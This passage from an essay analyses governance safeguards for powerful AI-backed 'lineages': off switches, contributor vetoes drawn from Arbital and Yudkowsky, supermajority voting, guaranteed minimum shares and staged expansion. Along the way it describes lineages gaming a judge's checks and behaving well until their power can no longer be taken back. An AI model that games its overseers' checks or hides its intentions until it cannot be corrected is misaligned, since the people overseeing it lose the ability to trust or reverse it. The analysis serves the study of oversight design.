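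That is still a big improvement, and Cederborg wasn't against off switches. He compared them to seat belts, which help sensible drivers but endanger anyone who thinks they make crashes harmless. He also compared them to brakes, which can get a driver safely to a place where something worse than a crash happens. Similarly, a switch that catches technical failures might help a team succeed at an aim it should never have had.

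The founders of a diversity hedge keep several lineages because they don't know which aim is best, so they can't simply settle the aim first. But a judge with a veto can only stop what she recognizes as bad. The founders would therefore have to spend some of their fifty years learning what to look for, as well as collecting records.

### Who gets the veto?

Arbital considers the possibility that 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it describes a vote by the extrapolated selves of the people who contributed to building the AI. They could accept or reject the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes, but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would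 shut down.

The argument for giving contributors the veto is that fairness doesn't require people who build a power to let others use it against them. The veto might protect artificial people who would otherwise be slaves, but it would be less likely to if the contributors were the ones who wanted slaves. Arbital would weight votes by contribution, but leaves open whether that means what people achieved, what they could have expected to achieve, or how much they did relative to what they could have done.

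In 2010, people discussing the plan online considered a similar veto for donors to the Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's proposal. One suggestion was to weight donors by the percentage of their income they gave instead of the amount. A reader asked whether this would encourage people to earn less, and it might. Someone who gives $10,000 of a $100,000 income could raise her percentage from 10 to 16 by taking a $50,000 job and giving $8,000.

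Whoever holds a veto can use it to bargain. The contributors might reject a first result they could live with if they expected to like the second better. Arbital's proposal would delete such calculations from their extrapolated selves, so that they considered only whether the result was too horrible to allow, but nobody could do this to a panel of real people.

Lineages can also respond to a veto. If a lineage with plans the judge would hate knows that she vetoes anything she scores below 5, it can make sure it scores at least 5 on everything she can check. Arbital suggests making extrapolated people forget that anyone would check on them, but this is no easier to arrange for real lineages.

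### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule makes it harder for a few bad judges to change anything. Suppose nine judges vote on whether to transfer part of the world to a particular lineage, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of judging correctly whether the transfer would be an improvement.

| Votes needed | Good transfers approved (percent) | Bad transfers approved (percent) | Judges who can force a transfer | Judges who can block one |
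|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 73 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 46 | 0.4 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.002 | 9 | 1 |

Requiring seven votes instead of five blocks more than 95 percent of the bad transfers that five would allow, but also about half of the good ones. More bad transfers would go through under either threshold if the judges tended to make the same mistakes, as AI judges do.

Yudkowsky at first wanted a similar asymmetry in his own plan, so that preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. In his example, there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

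He changed his mind about part of this before he finished the paper. If large changes need wide agreement, people may never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt, even when something much better is available. He observed that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. So he left the asymmetry as a possible rule for a society people might later choose to live in, and no longer wanted it in the starting design if it would make the design too hard to replace.

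A supermajority rule also favours whatever happens when a vote fails. Suppose A is expanding, every decision needs seven votes out of nine, and four judges approve of the expansion while five don't. If the rules let A expand until the judges stop it, A will keep expanding, but if the rules freeze A's share until the judges release it, the share will stay as it is. The judges hold the same opinions in both cases, so the founders determined the result when they chose the default.

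### A minimum for the losers

Founders could let the judge pick a winner but guarantee every losing lineage a small share. Suppose again that exactly one of A, B, C and D is good. If the founders have even odds of having appointed a sound judge, the judge picks the good one with probability 0.45.

| Minimum for each loser (percent) | S | Expected value if linear | Expected value if square root |
|---|---|---|---|
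| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the judge has nothing left to award, so the result is a permanent equal division. The 1 percent minimum loses almost no value if value is linear, and it adds about 0.05 if the good lineage does most of its good with its first resources. It can limit the harm from the judge's mistakes, but it barely reduces sensitivity to the judge, so she keeps almost all her power.

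An unconditional minimum share would also protect bad lineages. Yudkowsky worried that selfish voters might let everyone do as they liked with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, because the voters themselves would lose nothing under that rule. A guaranteed share would give a cruel lineage the same freedom. If each unit of its resources could do 100 times as much harm as a unit of the other lineages' resources could do good, the harm from its 1 percent would slightly outweigh the good from the other 99 percent.

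The founders could make the guarantee subject to conditions, such as a ban on torture. Somebody would then have to inspect every lineage and decide what counts as torture, which would give that person some of a judge's power. The founders could also keep a losing lineage in storage, as a seed bank keeps wheat. If they stored its AI systems and records without running them, the lineage could do no harm, and a later judge could revive it. But it would also do no good while stored, and storage would be a strange thing to do to a lineage with living people in it.

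### Expanding in stages

A judge's mistakes also matter less if her successors can correct them. Suppose each lineage begins with a quarter of the world, a new judge takes office every ten years, and each judge may move at most 5 percent of the world from one lineage to another. The choice between any two judges then affects at most a tenth of the world in that decade. Giving one lineage everything would take 150 years and fifteen judges who all favoured it. The limit offers little protection if they all favour it for the same bad reason.

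Expanding a lineage in small steps can also produce evidence that equal shares can't, because the judges can see how it behaves at each size. They can't see how it would behave once nobody could take anything back, and a lineage that intends to abuse its power has good reason to behave well until then.

If the founders want transfers to stay reversible, they have to stop while the other lineages are still strong enough to undo them. Suppose this means that no lineage may hold more than 45 percent of the world and the losers divide the rest equally. If value is linear in the good lineage's share, even a sound judge, who is right eight times in ten, would then achieve an expected value of just under 0.40. That is no better than backing A today, and about half of the 0.8 she could achieve without the limit. If value grows with the square root of that share, she would still achieve 0.62.

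If reversal is easier than expansion, judges may often undo good transfers. Suppose seven of nine judges must approve a transfer, but any three can undo it at the next review. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time and votes afresh, three or more would vote to undo a good transfer 54 percent of the time. Resources would keep moving back and forth, and people would have little reason to build on land that might soon change hands.

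Some arrangements are easier to leave than others, so the founders have a reason to try those first. Yudkowsky used this argument to defend starting with humanity's collective wishes instead of giving each person a separate wish. He thought a collective decision could later hand everything over to individuals, but that separate individuals would have no way to remake the whole system together. He admitted that this order was not neutral, because if libertarians are right that it is wrong to impose a collective decision on people, starting with one would be wrong even as a precaution.

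Reversing a transfer also doesn't reverse its effects on people. If C governs a region for thirty years and then loses it, the children who grew up there will still have C's education, and anyone who died because of C's laws will still be dead. An enforcer of fixed shares mostly has to keep lineages from taking one another's territory, but an enforcer of reversals would have to take territory from a lineage that had acquired it legally, possibly against the wishes of everyone who lived there. It would need to be stronger than the largest lineage and willing to act whenever the judges told it to, and the founders could not reverse the enforcer's own decisions.
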